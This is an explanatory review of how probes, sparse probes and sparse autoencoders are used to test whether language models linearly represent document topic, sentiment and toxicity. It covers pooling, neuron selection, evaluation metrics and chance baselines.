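# Sparse probing and linear representations of topic, sentiment and toxicity in language models

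## What does it mean to say that a model represents a document's topic, sentiment or toxicity linearly?

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. The researcher freezes the model and trains only the classifier. Early probing studies looked mostly for grammar and sentence structure, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Other studies look for properties of whole passages, including topic, sentiment (whether they praise or condemn) and toxicity (whether they are abusive). Researchers often say that a model represents a property linearly when a classifier can predict it well using only a weighted sum of the model's numbers.

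In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also found that these papers use the term for more than one claim.

### One review through a transformer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The short film review "The cast is superb, but the film is dull." has about eleven tokens. A lookup table gives each token a vector, which is a few thousand numbers long in a mid-sized model. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output.

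Attention, one of the two parts of a layer, moves information between positions. At "dull", it gives every earlier token a weight and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions, so the vector at "dull" can include the information that "dull" describes the film. The models in this literature are mostly GPT-style, and their attention doesn't use later tokens. The vector at "superb", which comes before "dull", therefore holds nothing about "dull", while the vector at the final full stop can hold information from the entire review.

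The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. The neurons are the numbers just after the nonlinear function. Leaving out some rescaling, the whole layer is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

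where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its part. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the stream with one vector per vocabulary item and converts the results into probabilities for the next token. "Activation" is the general word for the vector a model computes at one layer for one token, whether it comes from the residual stream or from the neurons.

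In the feed-forward layers, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a sparse probe may find single neurons that are meaningful by themselves. The residual stream has no comparable operation that singles out its coordinates, so a concept may lie at any angle to them. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for small sets of informative neurons in the feed-forward layers in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*.

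### The linear probe

Let h be an activation and let the label be 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. A linear probe computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a vector of weights with the same length as h, b is a single number, and p is the probability the probe assigns to "positive". Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. A document has many activations but the formula takes only one, so we first have to combine them into a single vector, as the next section explains.

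A two-dimensional example shows what w does. Suppose w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An activation at (1.5, 0.5) scores 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.82. One at (0.5, 1) scores −1, which becomes 0.27. The points that score 0 form a straight line perpendicular to w. In thousands of dimensions, they form a hyperplane, a flat boundary that is still perpendicular to w. Moving an activation along w changes the prediction faster than moving it in any other direction. Moving it at right angles to w, for example by (1, 2), doesn't change the prediction. So two texts get different predictions only if their activations differ along w. Dividing w by its length gives a direction, and Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) obtained one of their sentiment directions this way in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*.

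Topic usually has more than two values, so a researcher can train a separate probe to distinguish each topic from all the others, which produces one weight vector per topic. A "sports direction" is then the direction that separates sports from the other topics in the dataset, and it could change if those topics were different.

One reason to expect a classifier as simple as a linear probe to work is that the model is built from the same operation. In the classic feed-forward design, each neuron takes a dot product with the incoming vector, adds a bias and applies a nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer could read any property that a linear probe can read in one step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats linear decodability as a decent heuristic for what later computation can easily read out. It is only a heuristic, because the model may not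 use a property even if later layers could read it.

### Readable, directional, used

In its weakest sense, "represents sentiment linearly" means that some linear classifier, or probe, can recover sentiment from the model's activations. The evidence for this is a good score, compared with suitable baselines, on texts the probe did not see in training. Lee and colleagues argue that even this claim is incomplete unless it specifies the model, the layer, the exact feature and the dataset. Their best example is a small GPT trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99 percent at a middle layer. The board position was linearly readable all along, but the first probes used the wrong labels for it.

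A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) fed two hidden variables through a nonlinear network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly. They then reversed the test and measured how much of the variation in the network's features the two variables could explain. The variables explained roughly 20 percent in the random network, but over 99 percent in a network trained on the task with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights). This was a simulation, and the follow-up experiments used image models, so the results are weak evidence of how often text probes mislead in this way. They do show that a probe can score highly whether the variables explain nearly all of the variation in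 a network's features or only a small part of it.

A stronger claim is that sentiment is directional, meaning that it varies along one direction of activation space, or a few, and that the same direction applies across contexts. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) gives a strict version based on pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as a review and the same review with its verdict reversed. The concept is directional if the change in every pair follows one fixed vector, varying only in length. A classifier can separate two classes even if this isn't even approximately true, because it only needs all the positives on one side of the boundary. Evidence for a direction therefore has to come from consistency. A direction fitted on film reviews should also order restaurant reviews by sentiment, and different fitting methods should find nearly the same direction.

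A linear representation can use more than one direction. Some models represent the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, count this as compatible with linearity because a plane is a linear object, just as a line is. They also point out that papers use "direction" for both the probe's w and a displacement, such as the average activation of positive reviews minus the average activation of negative ones. The two are not interchangeable, even though both are lists of numbers of equal length, because w describes how to measure the concept and the displacement describes how the activations differ. If one coordinate of the activation space is stretched by a factor of ten, the displacement's entry for that coordinate grows tenfold, while w's entry has to shrink tenfold to keep the same readout.

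The strongest claim is that the model's later computation depends on the direction. No probe score can establish this, because a probe can recover information that the model fails to use. In one test in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a language model had to output the right value from about fifty candidates. When it output a wrong one, a linear probe on its final layer still recovered the right one 74 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

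Showing that a model uses a direction requires intervening on it. If d is a unit vector along the direction, a researcher can replace the activation h with h − (h·d)d, which removes only the component along d, and then let the model finish its computation. A researcher can also add a multiple of d to shift the activation along that direction. Tigges and colleagues compared removing the sentiment direction with removing random directions. If only removing the sentiment direction makes the model worse at judging reviews, that direction matters to the output, though the model may also use other representations of sentiment. Barez and colleagues argue similarly that a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing a request without fully capturing how the model represents refusal.

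A poor probe score also doesn't prove that the model makes no use of the activations being probed. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, swapping the activations at some middle-layer positions changed the model's answer, although probes at those positions recovered little about the count.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons often don't stand for single concepts. To study why, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was rarely present, it stored more features than it had dimensions by using overlapping directions, which caused some interference. This is called superposition. Large models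 may do the same on a far bigger scale, which would explain why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, since such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction estimated from limited data can pick up other features that happen to occur alongside the target. For example, if horror films got worse reviews in the training set, a sentiment probe might partly detect horror.

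A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is meant to undo the overlap without labels. It is a separate network that approximates an activation h as a sum of learned directions plus a constant, h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c. There are usually many more directions than h has dimensions, and training favours solutions in which nearly all the coefficients z are zero for any given token. Each learned feature is called a latent, and a person or another model has to work out afterwards what it responds to. The reconstruction is imperfect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.89 between the original and reconstructed activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, where 1 would mean exactly the same direction.

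The same experiment shows how an SAE can split a probe's direction into parts. Tiwari and colleagues took a linear probe for the truth of factual statements and ranked the SAE's 16,384 latents by how closely each aligned with the probe's w, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to each. The top 100 latents in the two rankings had only 12 in common. Ablating sets of latents that ranked high on both flipped between 13 and 27 percent of the model's answers, depending on the size of the set. Ablating latents that ranked high only for alignment with the probe flipped 6 percent, and ablating random latents flipped 1 percent. Much of what the probe weighted had little effect on the model's answer, though the experiment covered only one model and one concept, which was not a document-level one.

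### Properties of documents and properties of tokens

Topic, language, sentiment and toxicity are document-level concepts, meaning that they are properties of a whole passage. Token-level concepts describe one token or short phrase, such as whether "dull" is an adjective or whether "social" belongs to the compound "social security".

The boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Raters might label a long, polite forum post toxic because of one slur in the middle. A detector for that word, plus the rule "flag the text if it occurs anywhere", would reproduce the label, but averaging over a thousand tokens could make the signal too weak to detect. In the film review above, by contrast, "superb" is positive and "dull" is negative, and the overall verdict depends on weighing them, which no activation before "dull" can reflect. Topic is usually easier because many words in a text about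 football, for example, indicate the same topic.

Being in French is a property of a passage and of nearly every word in it, so a probe on averaged activations may succeed by detecting individual words rather than anything about the passage as a whole. Gurnee and colleagues note that such a probe can't distinguish a neuron for French in general from one that fires only on French nouns.

### The labelled texts

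Every probe inherits its idea of the concept from whoever labelled the training texts. Six collections are standard.

| Collection | Texts | Labels | Who assigned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | One-sentence film reviews | Negative to positive, for each sentence and each phrase inside it | Paid crowd workers |
| IMDB | Longer film reviews | Positive or negative | The reviewers, through their star ratings |
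| AG News | News headlines with short summaries | World, sports, business, or science and technology | Taken from the categories in a collection of news articles |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to internet discussion groups | One of 20 groups | The posters, by choosing where to post |
| Jigsaw toxic comments | Comments from Wikipedia discussion pages | Toxic, plus subtypes such as threat and insult | Crowd raters |
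| Civil Comments | Reader comments from news sites | Share of raters who called the comment toxic | Crowd raters |

SST is unusual in labelling phrases as well as whole sentences, which lets researchers compare the sentiment of a phrase with that of its sentence. 20 Newsgroups labels each message by the group it was posted in, so off-topic messages get the wrong topic label, and a probe can predict the label from names or signatures that recur in one group. The toxicity labels are the least settled. A Civil Comments score of 0.4 means that four in ten raters found the comment toxic. Researchers commonly convert the scores to yes-or-no labels with a threshold of 0.5, which gives that comment the same training label as one that no rater found toxic.

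## How is a sparse probe built for a whole document?

To build a probe for a property such as topic, a researcher collects labelled texts, runs the frozen model on them and saves the activations at one or more layers. The researcher then combines each text's activations into a single vector and, for a sparse probe, selects the few coordinates that the probe may use. Next, the researcher fits the weights, chooses the layer and settings on a separate set of validation texts, and evaluates the final probe once on test texts.

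### Texts and negative examples

A probe detects whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones, which may not be the concept the researcher had in mind. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of looking for a neuron that responds to politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, a neuron for politics in general will separate the two classes, because it fires on the politicians and not on the others. If the negatives are random tokens, a neuron for people's names will also separate them, because few random tokens are names. Ruling out both neurons requires negatives that include names of people outside politics and political text that doesn't name a politician.

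If the toxic examples come from a football forum and the harmless ones from an encyclopedia, a toxicity probe can score well by detecting informal writing, or football. Angry but civil comments from the same forum are much better negative examples.

Random negatives can also hide what a neuron does. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly when the negatives were other tokens chosen at random. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that they barely affected the score.

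Sometimes a probe can predict the label from something unrelated to the text's meaning. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including three AG News topics. A single SAE latent identified each topic with an AUC of about 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive text above a random negative one. They classed this result as spurious and attributed it to text length. Simple precautions remove some such clues. For example, when probing for programming languages, Gurnee and colleagues skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, where licence notices often appear.

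### Pooling

Suppose a text has T tokens, with activations h₁ to h_T at the chosen layer. Last-token pooling keeps only h_T. That activation can depend on the whole text, but the model computes it to predict the next token, and it may not retain all the information in the text. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues for pooling across positions because earlier context reaches each position in compressed and filtered form, so combining positions can recover a signal that no single position retains.

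Last-token pooling also depends on which token comes last. One task in Kantamneni and colleagues' collection was to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A latent that fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUC of 0.82, and an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data was also most active on punctuation. Giving every text the same ending would remove this clue. But an ending such as "The sentiment of this review is" may cause the model to compute something it otherwise would not.

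Mean pooling averages the token activations, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. For a linear probe, scoring this average gives the same result as scoring every token and averaging the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) defines its mean-pooled probe by the second method. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) displays individual token scores as heatmaps over the text.

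Averaging can dilute evidence that sits in one sentence. If a 200-token comment contains one abusive sentence of ten tokens, and the abusive tokens score 4 while the others score −1, the average is −0.75, compared with −1 for a comment with no abuse. A threshold between the two averages would separate these comments, but the variation among real comments would easily hide a gap of 0.25.

Maximum pooling takes the highest token score, so this comment gets a 4 however long it is. But a long harmless text has many chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. Another version builds a vector from the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. This vector may not resemble the activation at any actual token.

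Attention-weighted pooling learns which tokens should count. The version that Kantamneni and colleagues trained computes

score = Σ_t α_t (v·h_t), where α_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_s exp(q·h_s).

The vectors q and v are parameters of the probe, not the model, and are trained together. The product q·h_t determines a token's weight α_t, and v·h_t determines how far the token raises or lowers the score. The weights add up to 1. If q is zero, every token has equal weight and the result is mean pooling. If q is very large, nearly all the weight falls on one token. In the invented comment, suppose q·h_t is 3 for the abusive tokens and 0 for the rest. The ten abusive tokens then get 51 percent of the weight, and the score rises from −0.75 to about 1.57. Because the weights depend on the activations, the score is no longer a linear function of the activations. Success with this probe is therefore slightly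 weaker evidence for a linear representation than success with mean pooling.

The best method varies across the published comparisons. In Kantamneni and colleagues' results, replacing the last token with attention-weighted pooling raised the AUC from 0.72 to 0.81 for hate speech and from 0.79 to 0.85 for tweets expressing happiness. For political news, the AUC fell slightly, from 0.978 to 0.965. This is roughly what one would expect if abuse is concentrated in a few words and politics is not, although each result comes from a single dataset.

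For sentiment, the choice between last-token and mean pooling may matter little. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared them in three models and found that mean pooling raised the AUC by 0.006 to 0.015, which was not statistically significant. Maximum pooling did worse in every case, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage by applying a direction fitted at the last token to all the other tokens, whose activations can have different averages and spreads. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for environmental texts, while coordinate-wise maximum pooling worked best for social and governance texts.

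Learned weights can also perform poorly. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025), which probed for properties of whole short stories, average pooling did poorly, but the softmax weights described above often concentrated on a single token. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention-weighted probes did consistently worse than mean-pooled ones when one class was much rarer than the other. Its explanation is that the probe has to learn which tokens to weight as well as what to detect, and a few rare examples provide little training signal for learning the weights. The gaps were large with features designed to carry over between models, but small with ordinary activations from a single model.

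### Selecting k coordinates

A dense probe can use the pooled vector directly. A k-sparse probe can give non-zero weight to at most k coordinates, so the researcher needs a way to choose them. Each layer of Pythia-6.9B, the largest model that Gurnee and colleagues studied, has 16,384 neurons, which form about 134 million pairs and about 10¹⁹ sets of five. The best pair doesn't have to include the best single neuron, so adding neurons one at a time may miss the best set. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of neurons grows.

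Most researchers therefore give each neuron a score and keep the top k. The simplest score is the absolute difference between the neuron's mean activation on positive texts and its mean on negative ones. Another is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label. It also detects patterns that a linear probe can't exploit, such as a neuron that is moderately active on positive texts and either silent or very active on negative ones. Researchers can also train a dense probe with an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σ|w_j| to the training loss and pushes many weights to exactly zero. They then keep the neurons with the largest remaining weights.

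Take an invented layer with three neurons and a probe for sports articles.

| Neuron | Mean on sports articles | Mean on other articles | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

For k = 1, ranking by mean difference selects A. With a threshold halfway between A's two means, the probe labels an article as sport if A exceeds 0.5. For k = 2, the ranking also selects C. Lower activity in C indicates sport, so the probe gives it a negative weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for A and −1 for C. A typical sports article then scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and a typical other article scores 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, so the halfway threshold is 0.1. An article with A at 0.45 and C at 0.2 is below the threshold for the one-neuron probe, but the two-neuron probe labels it as sport because it scores 0.25.

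If neuron D is an exact copy of A, its mean difference is also 0.8, so D replaces C in the top two. The two-neuron probe is then no better than the one-neuron probe, because D contains nothing that A doesn't. Anyone looking at the scores would conclude that a second neuron doesn't help, even though A and C together would have done better. The L1 ranking has a different weakness. The penalty is the same whether A has a weight of 2 and D has none or both have a weight of 1, so the weight may be split between them, and both can rank below a less informative neuron.

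A method that finds the best pair would choose A and C and leave out D, which responds to sport just as strongly as A. Gurnee and colleagues point out that sparse probes can miss important neurons for this reason. They suggest removing the neurons already found and running the search again. Missing D also matters for experiments on the model, since ablating A may change little while D is still there.

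Mean differences also don't account for spread. If A's activation varied widely from one sports article to the next while C's hardly varied, C might be the better single neuron. The F-statistic corrects for this by dividing the variation between classes by the variation within them. But it still scores each neuron separately, so it can miss neurons that are useful in combination. Even B, which looks nearly useless alone, could be valuable if it tracked some irrelevant influence on A, because the probe could then subtract that influence.

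Gurnee and colleagues proposed two methods that select neurons jointly. Adaptive thresholding starts with a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on them and repeats with a smaller number each time. Their main experiments went from 256 neurons down to one, producing a probe at each step. Optimal sparse probing uses cutting planes to search for the subset of neurons with the lowest training loss. Fitting a probe to one subset gives that subset's loss and a lower limit on the loss of every other subset. The algorithm next tries the subset with the smallest lower limit, which tightens the limits for the rest. Once no remaining limit is below the lowest loss found so far, the subset with that loss is provably the best.

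That proof applies only to the training loss, at a particular strength of regularisation, and to the neurons the algorithm is given. To keep the running time manageable, Gurnee and colleagues gave it just the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences and stopped it after a minute, a limit it often reached. Whichever selection method they used, they then fitted a new probe to the k selected neurons, because weights fitted alongside many other neurons may not suit those k alone.

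The elaborate methods did little better than the simpler ones. The scores below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and missed cases. They are averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Running time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
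| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1 weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

At k = 1, the mean difference did as well as any other method. At larger k, where duplicate neurons start to matter, the methods that consider neurons jointly scored one or two points higher. Eight random neurons reached 0.755, so a fairly good score at k = 8 is weak evidence that those particular neurons are special. This random baseline may be too high, because Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in all these experiments.

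### Why sparse probes use neurons or latents

A concept can lie along a single direction of the residual stream even when a probe can't read it from a few of the stream's coordinates. Suppose a two-dimensional stream encodes sentiment along (1, 0), so a probe needs only the first coordinate. If we rotate the whole space by 45 degrees and adjust every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, the model computes exactly the same outputs, leaving aside some details of rescaling. But sentiment now lies along (0.71, 0.71), and a probe needs both coordinates. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a typical direction has some weight on nearly all of them.

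Neurons are different because of the nonlinear function. Rotating the vector before applying the function gives a different result from rotating it afterwards, so no adjustment to the matrices can undo the rotation. Coordinates that the model's operations single out in this way form a privileged basis, and training is somewhat more likely to align concepts with them. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on compound words in the early layers of Pythia-1B. The 50 most informative neurons predicted the label better than the 50 most informative coordinates obtained by multiplying the activations by a random matrix. Quirks of the training algorithm can also favour some coordinates of the residual stream, but there is much less reason to expect a concept to match one of them.

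SAE latents also have a privileged basis, because the SAE applies a nonlinear function to each one. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore selected latents by mean difference before fitting their SAE probes, but used all the coordinates when probing activations directly.

The same reasoning applies to the choice of penalty. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σw_j² to the loss, depends only on the length of w, which rotation doesn't change. An L1 penalty depends on the choice of coordinates. Kantamneni and colleagues used L1 for latents and L2 for ordinary activations. Coordinate-wise maximum pooling also depends on the choice of coordinates, which may be why they found it worked poorly on the residual stream.

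### Fitting, validation and the final test

Once the inputs are fixed, fitting is the easy part. The usual method is logistic regression, which chooses w and b to minimise

−(1/n) Σ_i [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ Σ_j w_j²,

where y_i is the label of text i, p_i is the probability the probe assigns to a positive label and n is the number of texts. The last term is the L2 penalty. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the training set.

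The layer, the pooling method, k and λ should be chosen without using the test texts. Suppose all 32 layers of a model would score 0.80 on unlimited data, and each measured score has a random error of about 0.02. If those errors are independent, the best of the 32 scores will average about 0.84. In practice the errors are correlated, because every layer is scored on the same texts, but the best score is still too high on average. Picking the layer on validation texts and then scoring only that layer on the test set avoids this bias.

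With more than 128 labelled examples, Kantamneni and colleagues held back a fifth of them for validation. With fewer, they used cross-validation, training several times and holding out a different part each time. They disclose a small leak from using test scores to choose which SAEs and values of k to carry into their main experiments. Gurnee and colleagues reported each concept's highest held-out score across layers, so their figures are probably a little high too.

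### Reading a curve of score against k

Fitting probes on k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and more neurons gives a curve of score against k. If the score is high at k = 1 and hardly improves, one neuron carries nearly all the information that the larger probes can extract. If the score climbs and then levels off at k = 5, about five neurons are enough. If it is still rising at several hundred, this suggests that the probe is combining many weak clues. Gurnee and colleagues saw this when they looked for a neuron that responds to false statements. Small probes did badly, and accuracy rose until it reached 90 percent at about 1,024 neurons. They suspected that the large probe was detecting the model's response to unexpected words rather than falsehood.

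The curve for random neurons belongs on the same plot because it also rises with k. A clear plateau is less common than the simple cases suggest. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments with SAE latents, scores on almost all the datasets kept rising with k, mostly smoothly, though a few jumped at a particular k.

A rise from k = 1 to k = 5 has at least three explanations. One is superposition, in which each of the five neurons responds to sport and to several unrelated things, and only their sum is reliable. Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons for "social security". Each also fired on many other phrases, but their combined activation separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers checked.

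The five neurons could instead respond to football, tennis, cricket, golf and athletics. "Sport" is then a union of narrower features, and no neuron is ambiguous. This can make a larger model look less sparse than a smaller one, since the larger model may have separate neurons for cases that the smaller model combines.

The remaining possibility is composition, where the label combines independent properties. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female footballer, which a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. Only the three together identify the category. For documents, "angry complaint about an airline" could work the same way, with one neuron for anger and another for air travel.

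Telling these apart requires looking at individual texts. In a union, a text about tennis activates the tennis neuron but not the other four. In both superposition and composition, several neurons fire on the same text, so their joint activity can't distinguish the two cases. Recording each neuron's activations on a large, varied collection of text helps. A neuron for air travel should fire on text about airports and flights generally, while a neuron in superposition should also fire on text with no evident connection to them.

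### Mixture-of-experts models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used these curves to compare mixture-of-experts language models with ordinary, dense ones. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward part of a layer with many separate ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The study tested whether neurons inside experts are more likely to stand for single concepts than neurons in dense models.

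They tested 12 models on 58 concepts in four categories: parts of speech, LaTeX (a typesetting language), computer code and natural-language text. The labels applied to individual tokens, so they did no pooling. They collected 5,000 tokens for each concept, half positive and half negative, and for each expert kept only the tokens the router had sent to it. They ranked neurons by absolute mean difference and fitted probes with an L2 penalty at seven values of k from 1 to 64. For each concept, they reported the best layer or the best expert.

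The experts scored much higher than the dense models. The gap was widest at k = 1, where the experts often scored close to their maximum, while dense models needed more neurons to match them. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many. Models that send each token to a smaller share of their experts also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6 percent of its experts for each token, scored higher than Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing reduces superposition.

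The comparison may favour the experts. A mixture-of-experts model has hundreds or thousands of them, while a dense model has a few dozen feed-forward layers, so taking the best result gives the mixture-of-experts model many more chances of a lucky score. The main text describes a split into 75 percent training and 25 percent test data, with no separate validation set for choosing the best result.

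Filtering by expert also changes the task. If 80 percent of the tokens reaching an expert are positive, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 of 0.89, compared with 0.67 on a balanced set. Positive tokens that the router sends to other experts also don't count as misses, so an expert could score almost perfectly on code while handling only a small part of the code in a document. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, and present the result as a measure of representation inside the expert.

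It is unclear how far the finding applies to whole documents. The four categories don't include sentiment or toxicity, and pooling would mix tokens that went to different experts. Herbst and colleagues also described whole experts and found that most performed narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, though a few were closer to a subject, including one that worked mainly on legal and patent documents. If most experts are this narrow, a probe for a document's topic may need neurons from many of them, even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

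## What score counts as better than chance?

A classifier that ignores its input still gets some answers right. Its score depends on the metric, how common each label is, and luck, which matters more when there are few test texts. A probe that beats this chance level is using something correlated with the label, but that may only be a few words or the length of the text. To rule out such explanations, researchers compare the probe with baselines, such as a classifier that uses only word counts.

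### Four metrics and their chance levels

Accuracy is the share of texts that the probe labels correctly. Random guessing gets 50 percent when there are two equally common labels and 25 percent when there are four. When one label is more common than the rest, always giving that label does better than random guessing. If 90 percent of comments are harmless, a program that labels every comment harmless is 90 percent accurate but never finds a toxic one.

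F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged texts that are positive and recall R is the share of positive texts that the probe flags. It ignores harmless comments that the probe correctly leaves unflagged. If a share p of the texts are positive, answering "yes" every time gives a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This baseline is 0.18 when a tenth of the texts are positive and 0.67 when half are, and flagging texts at random never beats it on average. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore well above this baseline when a tenth of the texts are positive, but below it when half are.

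Gurnee and colleagues also examine precision and recall separately. High recall with low precision suggests that the chosen neurons respond to something broader than the concept, or to unrelated things as well. High precision with low recall suggests that they respond to only part of the concept.

AUC, the chance that a random positive text ranks above a random negative one, depends only on the order of the scores, so it requires no threshold. Suppose two toxic comments score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four toxic-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A probe with no information gets 0.5 whatever the share of positives.

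Average precision also uses the ranking. It is the mean of the precision at each positive text, counting down the list from the highest score. In the same example, precision is 1 at the first toxic comment and 2/3 at the second, which is third in the list, so average precision is 0.83. If the scores carry no information, average precision is about p.

| Share of positives | Accuracy, always giving the commoner label | F1, always answering "yes" | AUC | Average precision |
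|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 percent | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 percent | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A detector can have a high AUC and still be annoying to use. If 50 out of 1,000 harmless comments score higher than all 10 toxic ones, and the other 950 score lower than all of them, the AUC is 0.95. But a moderator working down the list from the highest score would read 50 harmless comments before reaching the first toxic one, and the average precision is just under 0.10.

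To compare tasks with different chance levels, researchers can rescale a score as (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect score. An accuracy of 80 percent becomes 0.60 with two balanced classes and 0.73 with four. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses 1 − (the probe's error)/(the error of a probe trained on shuffled labels), which is equivalent if the shuffled-label probe performs at chance. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) reports the chance level next to each score. Its probes for types of reasoning step had an average precision of 0.898 with seven types (chance 0.143) and 0.808 with five (chance 0.200). Rescaling changes these to 0.88 and 0.76, which widens the gap from 0.09 to 0.12.

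### Guessing on a small test set

Random guessing on a balanced test set of n texts scores 50 percent on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n). With 100 texts the standard deviation is 5 points, so about 95 percent of guessing scores fall within 10 points of 50 percent. A score of 58 percent on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a probe does better than chance. Halving the 10-point margin takes four times as many texts. Kantamneni and colleagues used at least 100 test examples for each task and 1,945 on average. A balanced test set of that average size has a margin of about 2 points.

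AUC has a similar margin. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) notes that AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney statistic, a standard measure of whether one group tends to have higher values than another, so researchers can test it for significance. With 50 positive and 50 negative texts, an uninformed probe's AUC falls between 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 percent of cases. With 10 positives and 90 negatives, the range widens to 0.31–0.69. For a rare label such as toxicity, the number of positive test texts usually matters more than the size of the test set.

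Comparing two probes on the same texts requires a separate calculation, because only the texts on which they disagree show which is more accurate. Suppose that out of 200 texts, probe A alone is right on 20 and probe B alone is right on 10. A's accuracy is 5 percentage points higher. But if the probes were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 10 would occur about one time in ten.

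All these margins assume that the texts are independent. A hundred comments by five people contain much less evidence than a hundred comments by a hundred people.

### The best of 32 layers

Reporting the best layer's test score exaggerates how good a useful probe is and can make useless probes look informative. If none of a model's 32 layers has any information about the label, each layer's score on 200 balanced texts has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points around an average of 50 percent. If the scores were also independent, the highest would typically be about two standard deviations above average, or about 57 percent, and the chance that at least one layer would pass the usual 5 percent significance test would be about 81 percent. Correlation between layers makes the real inflation smaller, but the scores alone don't show how much smaller.

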